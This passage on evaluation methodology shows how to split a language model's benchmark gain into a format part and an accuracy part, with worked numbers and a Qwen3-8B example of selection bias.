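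If a paper has no such controls but reports how many outputs contained an answer, readers can still make an estimate. Let v be the share of outputs with a readable answer and a the accuracy among those. The score is v · a, and the gain from the first model to the second is

v₁a₁ − v₀a₀ = (v₁ − v₀) · (a₀ + a₁)/2 + (a₁ − a₀) · (v₀ + v₁)/2

The first term is the format part and the second is the accuracy part. If a base model gives readable answers to 40% of the questions and gets half of those right, it scores 20%. If the trained model gives readable answers to 95% and gets 60% of those right, it scores 57%. Of the 37-point gain, about 30 points come from format and 7 from accuracy.

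This estimate can mislead, because the questions a model answers in the right format may be easier than the rest. The figures for Qwen3-8B from Westerhoff and colleagues are a useful test, because the model's weights stayed the same and only the 1+1 example was added. With the original prompt, about 56% of the outputs contained a real answer, and about 40% of those were correct. With the example, nearly all outputs contained an answer, and 34% were correct. The formula divides the rise of 11.6 points into 16.2 for format and −4.6 for accuracy. The accuracy figure is probably negative because the model mostly answered the easier questions under the original prompt, not because it became worse at mathematics.

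The team can reduce this error by comparing accuracy only on questions that both models answered in a readable form. Both models are then scored on the same questions, so a difference in accuracy is better evidence that the data changed something other than the format. The result applies only to those questions, and if the base model gave readable answers to only 5% of the full test, there may be too few to show a difference. In that case the team needs a better prompt or a short SFT stage before it can measure the effect of the preference data.
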